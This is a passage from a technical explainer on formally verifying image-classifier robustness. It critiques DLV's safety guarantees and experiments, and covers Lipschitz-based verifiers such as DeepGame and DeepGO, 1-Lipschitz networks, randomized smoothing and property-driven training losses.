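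Theorem 3 also doesn't establish general safety. Establishing it requires manipulations that are minimal in at least one layer. If they are, and the steps fit the region, Theorem 2 gives general safety for that layer's region, and the condition on regions extends the result back to the input. Huang and colleagues can't confirm minimality, so they argue instead that the manipulations get finer from layer to layer and that, in discrete settings, this process ends at the unit step, but hidden layers have no such unit.

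### Mapping activations back to the input

To determine the class of a hidden activation, DLV works backwards one layer at a time to find an input that produces it, then runs the network on that input. Several inputs may produce the same activation, but they all get the same class, so DLV can use any of them. For ReLU layers, DLV uses Z3 to solve for the earlier values. For layers that use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that has an inverse, DLV applies the inverse directly.

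DLV works backwards from a hidden activation to check whether any input in the original region produces it. If Z3 finds no such input, DLV discards the activation. Running only the remaining layers on the activation would be quicker, but would skip this check.

In the small network, a step of 0.4 gives a grid of 25 points in the hidden region. Three of them have class 2, and Z3 can solve for the inputs that produce them:

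| Hidden activation (h1, h2) | Input that produces it | In the square of radius 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.9) | (0.8, −0.1) | no |
| (0.7, 1.3) | (1, −0.3) | no |
| (1.1, 1.3) | (1.2, −0.1) | no |

DLV would discard all three, along with the five points where h2 is −0.3, which no ReLU can output. It would then correctly report that the square is safe with respect to the manipulations.

Max-pooling layers are harder to reverse because they keep only the largest value in each block and discard the rest. To reverse one, DLV replaces the largest value in the original block and leaves the others unchanged. As described, this can fail even for activations that real inputs produce. For example, if a block holds 5, 4, 1 and 0 and the target maximum is 3, replacing the 5 with a 3 leaves a maximum of 4.

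When the search starts in a hidden layer and the user has not specified an input region, DLV only has to find some input that produces the activation and is classified differently from x. This check does not limit how far that input is from x. All the main image experiments started in a hidden layer.

### Selecting the most extreme values

A layer may have thousands or millions of values, too many to search together, so DLV lets only some of them change. It calculates the average value in the layer and selects the values furthest from it, up to a number the user sets. Huang and colleagues expect these values to carry the most explicit information about the image, so that changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried selecting values by their derivatives, which worked less well in their experiments.

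In later layers, DLV selects one value for each value it selected in the previous layer. From the new values that depend on the earlier one, it picks the one furthest from the average. The number of selected values therefore doesn't grow as the search goes deeper.

A coordinate's distance from the average doesn't measure its influence on the class. At the input (1, 0.5), the average is 0.75 and both coordinates are 0.25 away from it, so the rule could pick either. If it picks x2, lowering x2 by 0.6 reveals the change to class 2. If it picks x1, the search finds no change by raising x1, and none by lowering it until x1 reaches −0.5. If the search stops before that point, DLV would report the input as safe, although lowering x2 by just over 0.5 changes the class.

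Selection also conflicts with the condition on regions. Suppose DLV selects only h1 in the hidden layer and keeps h2 at 0.5. The input (1, 0.1) produces the activation (1.1, 0.9), which lies outside this region however much DLV widens the range for h1. Huang and colleagues write that a suitable region always exists, but this is guaranteed only if all the affected values can change. If we let h2 vary freely, the region contains the activation, but the search never reaches that activation.

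A class change that DLV finds is still genuine, because the network classifies the resulting input differently. A "safe" result covers at most changes to the selected values alone.

### Features and search paths

Even the selected values have too many combinations to search. In the digit experiment, DLV could change up to 150 values, each by one step up or down, which gives 3^150 combinations, or about 4 × 10^71. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the values into groups, which they call features and assume to be independent. With five values per feature, each of the 30 features has 3^5 = 243 combinations, so searching them separately means checking only 7,290 points.

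The assumption fails when a class change requires two features to change together. Suppose h1 and h2 are separate features, and each can move by up to 0.8 from the hidden activation (1.5, 0.5). Lowering only h1 to 0.7 keeps it above h2, and raising only h2 to 1.3 keeps it below h1, so neither change alone alters the class. Making both changes gives (0.7, 1.3), which has class 2. The input (1, −0.3) produces this activation, so the class change can occur in any input region that contains that point.

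DLV can still find some of these joint changes, because it handles the features in sequence and keeps earlier changes when it moves to the next one. Whether it finds them depends on which values it keeps. In the example, it finds class 2 if it keeps h1 at 0.7 while it searches h2, but not if it keeps h1 at 2.3.

- Single-path search uses one fixed order, starting with the most prominent features. It is fast, but a failure to find a class change applies only to the points on that path.
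- Multi-path search considers different orders and can find adversarial examples closer to the original image. Trying all of them is out of the question for 30 features, which have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders.

DLV uses Monte Carlo tree search for multi-path search, sampling paths and concentrating on the promising ones. Huang and colleagues note that it is guaranteed to converge with infinite sampling. A run that stops after 20 minutes has no such guarantee. With either kind of search, a class change is still valid evidence, but a "safe" result no longer proves even safety with respect to manipulations, because the search may have skipped points that those manipulations can reach.

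### Refinement to a set precision

Exact refinement by layer can force the steps to become very small. In the small network, moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.9) leaves h1 at 1.5 but lowers x1 − x2 from 0.5 to −0.3, so the ReLU sets h2 to 0. Starting from 0.5, steps of 0.4 can take h2 to 0.1 and −0.3 but not to 0. Steps of 0.1 can reach 0, but they increase the number of points in the hidden region from 25 to 289.

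Even that is enough only for moves between the nine points that the input search visits. The definition requires refinement at every point of the square. The ReLU can shorten a move there by any amount, so no fixed step would be small enough. Huang and colleagues report that precise calculations led to steps that were too small and an unacceptable amount of work.

DLV therefore accepts an approximate refinement. The required activation can lie in the box of one of the hidden steps, rather than exactly at the end of the sequence, if the ends of that step are no further apart than a set precision. (The paper also writes this precision as ε, but it is unrelated to the distance between inputs.) In the example, a precision of 0.4 makes the step of 0.4 acceptable, because the activation (1.5, 0) lies between (1.5, 0.1) and (1.5, −0.3).

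Theorem 3 no longer holds after this change. Both ends of the hidden step may have the class of x while the activation between them has another class. Ruling this out requires the hidden step to be minimal, the condition that refinement was meant to make less important. The points DLV checked in earlier layers remain checked, but the deeper search may now miss a class change that a shallower one could have reached. In the image experiments, the precision was 1.0, as large as the step in the first layer searched.

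### Experiments in 2017

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a MacBook Pro laptop with 8 GB of memory. They tested four image classifiers:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, with a network that is more than 99% accurate
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes
- GTSRB: German traffic signs in 43 classes
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with the VGG16 network

In each case, a selected value could move by one step of 1 in either direction, and each feature had five values.

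| Dataset | Parameters in the network | First layer searched | Most values allowed to change | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | first hidden layer | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | first hidden layer | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | not stated | first hidden layer | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet | 138,357,544 | second layer | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not stated |

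On MNIST, DLV found a class change for most images by altering fewer than 100 of the first layer's values, and for some by altering fewer than 30. With a limit of 40 values, it could search every layer up to the output and find the network safe in all of them. This is the only image experiment for which Huang and colleagues describe a complete run of the algorithm.

On CIFAR-10, they raised the limit in steps of 20, from 25 values to 145, and mapped a point near the edge of each region back to an image. The network kept the original class until the last image, which it classified as a truck. With a limit of 500 values, they found many more adversarial examples, but the changes were visible to people. At that limit, the check depends more on the assumption that everything in η has the same true class, because the region includes images that differ noticeably from the original.

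DLV used multi-path search on the traffic signs. It took about 20 minutes to turn a stop sign, recognised with confidence 1.0, into an image that the network classified as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.79. It took only seconds to turn a speed limit sign of 80 into an image classified as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.99. DLV also easily changed a "go right" sign into one classified as "go straight".

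The ImageNet experiment included two pictures of street signs. By changing 6,346 values (0.2% of the layer), DLV turned one into an image that the network classified as a bird house. For the other, it searched changes to up to 20,000 values (about 0.6% of the layer), treating them as independent groups of five. It found no adversarial example and reported the image as safe.

These runs covered much larger networks than other verifiers could handle at the time, but the safe results are much weaker guarantees than a current verifier's proof, which covers every point of the stated input region. Huang and colleagues concluded that verification with DLV takes time exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

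### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV's ability to find adversarial examples with that of two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount. JSMA estimates how each pixel affects the outputs and changes the pixels that bring the network closest to a chosen wrong class.

The first comparison of the methods used one image of a handwritten 7. FGSM succeeded only at ε = 0.4, the largest value tried, and the network then classified the image as a 9. JSMA produced an image classified as a 3, at a reported L2 distance of 0.17. Multi-path DLV, working directly on the pixels, also produced a 3, but at a distance of 0.14. Exploring several paths can therefore lead to a closer adversarial example, but this result comes from a single image.

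The larger comparison used 500 test images. Here DLV searched the first hidden layer along a single path. The distances are averages over the images for which each method succeeded:

| Method and setting | Success rate | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
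| DLV, up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, pixel change of 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, pixel change of 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances must be on a different scale from the usual L1 and L2, because the usual L1 distance between two images is never smaller than the L2 distance. They are probably averages per pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a usual L2 distance of 2.8, but an average of 0.1 per pixel, which is close to the reported 0.08. The difference in scale doesn't affect comparisons within a column.

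When all three methods succeeded on nearly every image, JSMA made the smallest changes and FGSM the largest, with DLV in between. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it tried all ten classes as targets, so Huang and colleagues consider its running time similar to DLV's.

The results also show that a failed DLV search can be weak evidence of robustness. With a limit of 75 values, DLV found no adversarial example for 47.7% of the images, while JSMA at its stronger setting failed on only 1%. If both methods used the same images, at least 46.7% of them had an adversarial example that DLV did not find. (Some of the percentages are impossible with exactly 500 images, so the sets may have differed slightly.) JSMA's examples were also closer to the originals on average than DLV's. JSMA's examples may lie outside the regions that DLV searched,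 in which case DLV's reports were not wrong about those regions. But taking "safe" to mean that there were no adversarial examples nearby would have been wrong for nearly half of the images.

### Does DLV find every misclassification?

Huang and colleagues claim that their framework can guarantee finding a misclassification if one exists. In the abstract, they limit this guarantee to a given region and family of manipulations. Goodfellow and Papernot objected in 2017 that the system relies on assumptions that rule out an absolute guarantee, such as the assumption that only some of the hidden units matter for each input. An adversarial example that changes one of the other units could escape detection.

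Theorem 2 supports the claim only if the manipulations are minimal, the steps fit the region, and the search follows every ladder. The image experiments don't meet these conditions. Huang and colleagues could not show that a step of 1 in a hidden layer is minimal, and DLV skips most of the combinations because it treats features as independent. Goodfellow and Papernot are therefore right about DLV as Huang and colleagues ran it, but their objection applies only to "safe" results, not to the adversarial examples that DLV finds.

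One could defend the claim against Goodfellow and Papernot's example by defining η to include only changes to the selected values. Any adversarial example that changes another unit, including theirs, would then lie outside the region. The guarantee would still depend on minimality and on visiting all the combinations. It would also apply to few real changes to an image, because changing a single pixel usually alters many values in the first layer, including ones that DLV did not select.

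An exhaustive search can also miss a class change. In the curve example, DLV could change both input values and treated them as one feature, so its shortcuts left out no points. It still missed the change because the steps were not minimal.

Very small problems can meet all the conditions. If only two pixels of an 8-bit greyscale image may change, there are 65,536 possible images, and running the network on all of them shows whether it classifies any of them differently from the original. Three pixels give about 16.8 million images, and ten give about 10^24.

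Surveys of verification describe DLV's guarantees in conflicting ways. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete, and concludes that if DLV finds no adversarial example, none exists for the region and manipulations considered. According to Liu and colleagues, the original DLV is always complete but sound only if the search tree is minimal. Meng and colleagues write that DLV is not guaranteed to be complete, that its soundness depends on how fine the steps are, and that it can miss violations.

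Part of the disagreement is about words. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real, which DLV can satisfy while still missing violations. They and Meng and colleagues therefore agree on the main point, that a "safe" answer may be wrong if the steps are too coarse. By the definitions used here, DLV is neither sound nor complete for general safety unless the conditions of Theorem 2 hold. The certification survey's conclusion requires those conditions too, and it treats minimality as given. (Liu and colleagues also wrote their own version of DLV, which is sound but not complete.)

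The surveys also disagree about whether DLV scales. The certification survey counts it as scalable because it ran on VGG16, which has more than a hundred million parameters, while Meng and colleagues say the number of points to search grows too quickly for large networks. DLV could run on VGG16 only because it left more than 99% of the layer's values out of the search.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. It also cites later work that uses a Lipschitz constant for the network to guarantee that the manipulations are minimal.

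## Using Lipschitz constants to make a finite search conclusive

A "safe" answer from DLV does not rule out misclassification between the points it visits. A Lipschitz constant can rule it out, because it limits how fast the class scores change with the input. If the score for the class of x exceeds the others by a large enough margin at a tested point, it remains the highest within a known distance of that point.

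### Covering a region with tested points

Let c be the class of x, and let L be a number such that the gap between c's score and any rival's score changes by at most L times the distance moved. If c leads by a margin m at a tested point, it still leads by at least m − L × r at every point within distance r. The network is therefore generally safe on a region η if two conditions hold:

1. Every point of η lies within r of some tested point.
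2. At every tested point, c has the highest score, with a margin above L × r.

The second condition serves the same purpose as minimal manipulations in Theorem 2. Unlike minimality, it is easy to check because it requires only L and the scores at the tested points.

In the small network, the gap y1 − y2 has Lipschitz constant L = 2 under L∞. The gap equals 2 × x2 where both ReLUs are active, and x1 + x2, x2 − x1 or 0 elsewhere, and none of these changes by more than twice the L∞ distance between two inputs. A nine-point grid with a spacing of 0.2 puts every point of the square of radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5) within r = 0.1 of a grid point, so the class cannot change in the square if the gap at every grid point exceeds Lr = 0.2. The smallest gap is 0.6, at the three points where x2 = 0.3, so the class is constant throughout the square.

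With a constant this tight, the grid is unnecessary, because the margin of 1 at (1, 0.5) alone proves safety for every radius below 0.5. A grid helps when the constant is loose. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) bounds each score separately and adds the two constants, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 here. The centre point then proves safety only below radius 0.25, the same limit as the 2δ rule. The nine points still prove it for 0.3, because 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 is less than 0.6.

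The test also prevents the mistake of a ladder search with a step of 0.4, which missed the strip of class 2 in the square of radius 0.6. With this spacing, r is 0.2, so the margins would have to exceed 0.4, but the smallest is 0.2. The search must return "unknown" or try a finer grid.

If the gap is at least some positive m everywhere in η, any grid with r below m/L proves the region safe. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Three values per coordinate make 9 points for two inputs, but about 10^374 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

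How far a point can be from the grid also depends on the distance used. The furthest point is the centre of a grid cell, which is half a spacing from the nearest corner under L∞, √n/2 spacings under L2 and n/2 spacings under L1, where n is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels, that is 14 spacings under L2 and 392 under L1.

Wu and colleagues' proof that the grid covers the region has a gap at the edge, much like the one in Theorem 2, because it assumes that the corners of every cell lie inside the region. In a square of radius 0.39 with a spacing of 0.2, the outermost grid points inside are 0.2 from the centre, so points on the edge are 0.19 from the nearest grid point rather than at most 0.1. Also testing the grid points just outside the region fixes this.

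### Where the constant comes from

Any number above the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is also valid, so overestimating L only makes the search slower. Underestimating it is worse, because the search can then appear to prove a false claim.

The simplest safe way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. In the small network the product is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which is exact for each score under L∞. In deeper networks the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave positive values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. The product is exact only when every layer stretches the same change as much as it can.

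Other tools analyse the layers together. FastLip and CROWN, which Wu and colleagues mention, bound how much a particular network's output can vary and usually need its weights.

Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the slope between two tested points never exceeds the true constant and may be far below it. The steep network from the discussion of Lipschitz robustness needs L = 400, but the slope between t = 0 and t = 0.2 gives an estimate of 2.

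The Lipschitz constant can be underestimated even when the weights are known. Under L2, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that the power method, the usual way to compute this value, approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore gives a constant that is too small, which makes the certified distance too large. Gram iteration approaches the value from above, so stopping it early does not underestimate the constant.

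Some layers have no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. The standard attention layer in transformers multiplies its inputs with each other, so its rate of change grows with the size of the inputs. It has a constant on any bounded region, but that constant may be too large to be useful.

### Searching for the maximum safe radius as a game

Checking whether a fixed region is safe gives a yes-or-no answer. The maximum safe radius measures how far the input can move in any direction without changing the network's classification. In the small network, this radius is 0.5 around (1, 0.5).

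Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, approximates this radius from both sides. The user supplies the network, the input, a norm, the largest distance to consider, a step size, a Lipschitz constant for each score and a way to divide the pixels into features. DeepGame then treats the search as a game:

1. The first player chooses a feature.
2. The second player chooses one value in that feature and moves it up or down by one step.
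3. They repeat this until the class changes or the input goes beyond the allowed distance.

Both players look for the class change closest to x, so together they carry out a single search. If both play optimally, the result is the finite maximum safe radius, which takes only grid points into account.

Monte Carlo tree search, which DLV also used, gives upper bounds on the distance to the nearest class change. The distance to the closest input found so far with a different class is always a valid bound, because the network does classify that input differently.

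DeepGame computes the lower bounds with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A* always expands the input with the smallest sum of the distance already moved and the estimated distance remaining. DeepGame estimates the remaining distance by dividing the current margin by the sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants. The class can't change within that distance, so the estimate is never too high and A* doesn't skip a closer class change. Once A* has explored everything up to some depth without finding a class change, the corresponding distance is a lower bound on the finite radius.

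Wu and colleagues prove that the finite radius exceeds the true one by at most r if every grid point has a margin of at least L × r. In the small network, a spacing of 0.2 gives a finite radius of 0.6 and r = 0.1, so the true radius is at least 0.5, which is its actual value. A spacing of 0.4 gives a finite radius of 0.8 and r = 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the margin at (1, 0.1) is 0.2, below the required 0.4, and subtracting r from the finite radius would give a lower bound of 0.6, which is too high.

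This condition is very hard to meet when the region contains a class change. The two highest scores must then tie somewhere between x and that change. Some grid point lies within r of the tie, so its margin is at most L × r. The condition requires a margin of at least L × r, so it can hold only if that point's margin is exactly L × r. That happens in the small network with L = 2 and a spacing of 0.2, because the boundary runs exactly halfway between two rows of the grid, but it would almost never happen in a real classifier. The error bound is therefore of little use in regions that contain an adversarial example, where one would most like to use it. In a smaller region without a class change, the condition can hold, and the grid then proves the region safe in the same way as the nine points did.

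The search time grows polynomially as the steps get smaller relative to the region, but exponentially with the number of inputs to the network. Wu and colleagues estimate that the full game tree has roughly 1000^20 nodes for small images such as handwritten digits and 50,000^100 for ImageNet photographs. DeepGame explores a small part of the tree and reports the best bounds it has found so far.

These bounds can be far apart. For one image of a handwritten 4, the L2 upper bound was 2.84 after a few iterations and the lower bound was 0.012. Changing a single pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps gives a distance of about 0.012. Each iteration of the tree search took minutes, while A* iterations took minutes at first and up to hours later. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and increased the number of features that could vary in the same image from 2 to 10, the gap between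 the bounds widened.

DeepGame was more impressive at finding class changes. Wu and colleagues compared it with other tools on the first 1,000 test images of two datasets, counting how many pixels each tool had to change on average:

| Tool | Pixels changed, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4 s | 2.9 | 5 s |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7.1 | 17 s | 3.5 | 16 s |
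| DLV | 13.0 | 181 s | 3.5 | 158 s |
| JSMA | 33.9 | 3 s | 19.6 | 1 s |

This comparison used an exaggerated A* estimate to reach class changes faster, so the lower bound no longer holds. The guarantees don't cover the number of changed pixels anyway.

They also examined the network that had won a public competition for recognising traffic lights, with an accuracy above 90%. Its inputs have 37,632 values, and changing fewer than five of them on average changed the class. Of 1,000 images, the network initially classified 500 as something other than green. DeepGame made it classify all 500 as green, with an average of 3.23 changes.

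In a second version of the game, the first player tries to prevent a class change by choosing the features least vulnerable to one. This tests whether limiting changes to some part of an image would protect it. For a picture of a ship divided into ten features, changes of more than 1.75 in L2 distance to any feature could alter the class, but at 0.48 there was at least one feature where they could not.

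*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) extends the approach to whole datasets by averaging the maximum safe radius over many inputs, and to videos, where the manipulations alter the apparent motion between frames.

### Reachability by Lipschitz optimisation

A fixed grid samples as densely where the margin is large as where it is small. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that chooses each new point using the results so far. DeepGO takes a network, a box of inputs, a function of the outputs, a Lipschitz constant K and an error tolerance. It returns the function's lowest and highest values in the box, to within the tolerance.

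With one varying input, DeepGO finds the lowest value as follows:

1. Evaluate the function at both ends of the interval.
2. From each evaluated point, draw lines that fall away on both sides with slope K. The function can't drop below these lines, which together look like the teeth of a saw.
3. Find the lowest tip of the saw and evaluate the function there. This replaces one deep tooth with two shallower ones.
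4. Repeat until the lowest tip is within the tolerance of the lowest value found.

In the small network, fix x1 = 1 and let x2 vary from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap y1 − y2 is 0.4 at x2 = 0.2 and 1.6 at x2 = 0.8. The method requires K to be above the true constant of 2, so take K = 3. Lines that descend from these two values with a steepness of 3 meet at x2 = 0.3, at a height of 0.1. The gap is therefore at least 0.1 on the whole segment, so two evaluations are enough to prove that the class doesn't change there. A third evaluation, at x2 = 0.3, gives a gap of 0.6 and raises this lower bound to 0.35. The smallest gap must then lie between 0.35 and 0.4, and its true value is 0.4.

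When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests the searches. It runs a complete search over the second input for each value of the first that it tests, and so on. The errors from each level add up. If each level needed ten evaluations, two inputs would take 100 runs of the network and eight would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that concentrates on the most promising searches, but they also prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that vary. The number of neurons affects only the time for each run. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* likewise reports that DeepGO works with state-of-the-art networks but is restricted by the number of varying inputs.

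The property DeepGO checks depends on the choice of function. The largest margin by which any other class outscores the class of x determines general safety, while the range of a single score gives the smallest δ for that score.

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool for finding output ranges, on six networks with two inputs. DeepGO took 0.4 to 15.1 seconds, while SHERLOCK took almost ten minutes on the slowest network and Reluplex timed out on four of the six. The times for the other tools came from an earlier paper that used a more powerful computer. However, DeepGO is particularly well suited to networks with only two inputs.

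The experiments with handwritten digits used seven networks with up to 19 layers. The images were shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and eight pixels at a time could take any brightness. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence was originally 99.95% and stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% as the pixels varied. Because it stayed above 50%, the class could not change. The raw score for 0 was originally 11.8 and ranged from 7.0 to 13.4, so the smallest δ for this score is about 4.8. For an image of a 9, changing the same eight pixels could reduce one network's confidence to 1.8%, while another's never fell below 94.2%.

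These results are guaranteed only if K is at least the true Lipschitz constant. To speed up the search, DeepGO can estimate K by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points and multiplying it by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise convergence, because the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many points. But a real search stops after finitely many points, when the estimate may still be too low. Suppose a gap is 1 at both ends of an interval and falls to −1 in between. The first estimate of K is 0, so the sawtooth lower bound is flat and the search can stop at once with a lowest value of 1. A run with an estimated K therefore provides good evidence but not a proof. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same nested search, with the same formula for K and the same argument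 about the limit.

### Networks with a small constant built in

Both tools take a finished network, whose Lipschitz constant is already fixed. A network can instead be designed so that its constant is small and known in advance. Most networks designed this way have L = 1 under the L2 norm and are called 1-Lipschitz.

With L2 distance for both inputs and outputs, a 1-Lipschitz network satisfies the epsilon-delta criterion at every input, for every ε, with δ = ε. The class stays the same whenever the margin exceeds √2 × ε, so the margin divided by √2 is a certified radius, a distance within which the class can't change. Finding this radius requires running the network once on the input, with no search.

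The small network has an L2 Lipschitz constant of √2. If we divide its scores by √2, it becomes 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions. The margin at (1, 0.5) drops from 1 to about 0.71, and dividing this margin by √2 gives a certified radius of 0.5, which is the true maximum safe radius. In larger networks, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one.

Brau and colleagues show why the Lipschitz constant matters more than the margin. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

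A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so keeping each layer's constant at 1 keeps the network's at or below 1. ReLU already has a constant of 1. For the linear layers, designers mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and leave all L2 distances unchanged. Because these matrices scale all directions equally, the product is also a tighter bound than in the example with 10 and 0.1.

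There are two main ways to make the matrices exactly orthogonal. One is to train an unrestricted matrix and convert it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, for example by subtracting its transpose and taking the matrix exponential of the difference. The other is to change the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Adding a penalty to the training loss is also possible, but it only brings the matrices close to orthogonal.

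Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the second route and train networks with up to two billion parameters. They approximate each update with a few matrix multiplications and reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. They also had to replace convolutions, which image networks normally use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves L2 distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, with no other effect. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

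Researchers measure these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks, including BRONet from 2025. All figures are percentages, and "extra data" means that the training set also included generated images:

| Dataset | Network | Extra data | Accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
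|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
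| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's, but the gap shrinks to half a point when BRONet uses extra data. LipNeXt is also more than twenty times larger than BRONet.

The table compares only networks with Lipschitz constraints, so it doesn't show how much the constraint itself lowers accuracy. The effect of a larger certified radius is clearer. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter network for ε = 1 instead of 36/255, its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, and its certified accuracy at ε = 1 was 22.4%. Similarly, an older CIFAR-10 network called AOL reaches 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 without extra data, more than LipNeXt's 43.3%, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

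The certified radii are also small. An L2 radius of 36/255 allows one value of an image to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two thirds of a step each. Changing every value by one full step gives an L2 distance of about 55/255, which is outside that radius. On an image with 150,528 values, the same change is outside even a radius of ε = 1.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two methods that currently give the best certified results for L2. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The averaging limits how fast the vote shares can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues show that after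 a suitable rescaling, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ = 0.5 and the top two classes would get 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified radius is about 0.64.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. The method estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. A 1-Lipschitz network gives a certificate after a single run and without this uncertainty, but its designers must build and train it for that purpose from the start.

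## Training networks to satisfy the epsilon-delta criterion

A 1-Lipschitz network meets the epsilon-delta criterion because its designers limit every layer. Training an ordinary network only for accuracy doesn't create such a limit. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that classified 99.3% of the MNIST test digits correctly, then tested the criterion with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The outputs stayed within δ for 85.6% of the images when they changed each image at random, but for only 0.49% when they used an attack to search for the worst change.

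For most inputs to a network that has not been trained to satisfy the epsilon-delta criterion, a verifier can only refute the criterion, so training has to come first. Casadio and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a network for a property, try to verify the property, and retrain if the proof fails.

### Turning the criterion into a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Training for a logical property requires a second loss, which is 0 when the property holds and grows as the violation gets worse.

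DL2, a method from 2019, builds this loss from the formula that states the property:

- "a ≤ b" costs a − b if a is larger than b, and nothing otherwise.
- "And" adds the costs of its parts.
- "Or" multiplies the costs, so the result is 0 as soon as one part holds.

For a single changed input x′, the epsilon-delta criterion becomes

constraint loss = max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ)

Suppose we want the small network to meet the criterion at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.4. At x′ = (1.3, 0.8) the scores are 2.1 and 0.5. The first score has risen by 0.6 and the second has not changed, so the loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At (1.1, 0.6) the first score has risen by only 0.2, and the loss is 0.

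We can write class invariance as a list of comparisons, one for each rival class, requiring the rival's score to be no higher than the required class's score. DL2 adds up the amounts by which rivals are ahead, which is the same total that Wurm's extra layers compute. Casadio and colleagues say that DL2 cannot express class invariance because picking the highest score is not a differentiable operation, but the comparisons avoid that operation. Flinkow and colleagues similarly use four comparisons joined by "or" to write an ACAS Xu property that requires "clear of conflict" not to have the highest score. The supposed lack of a loss function is therefore not a good reason to prefer the epsilon-delta criterion to class invariance.

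### Finding the worst input

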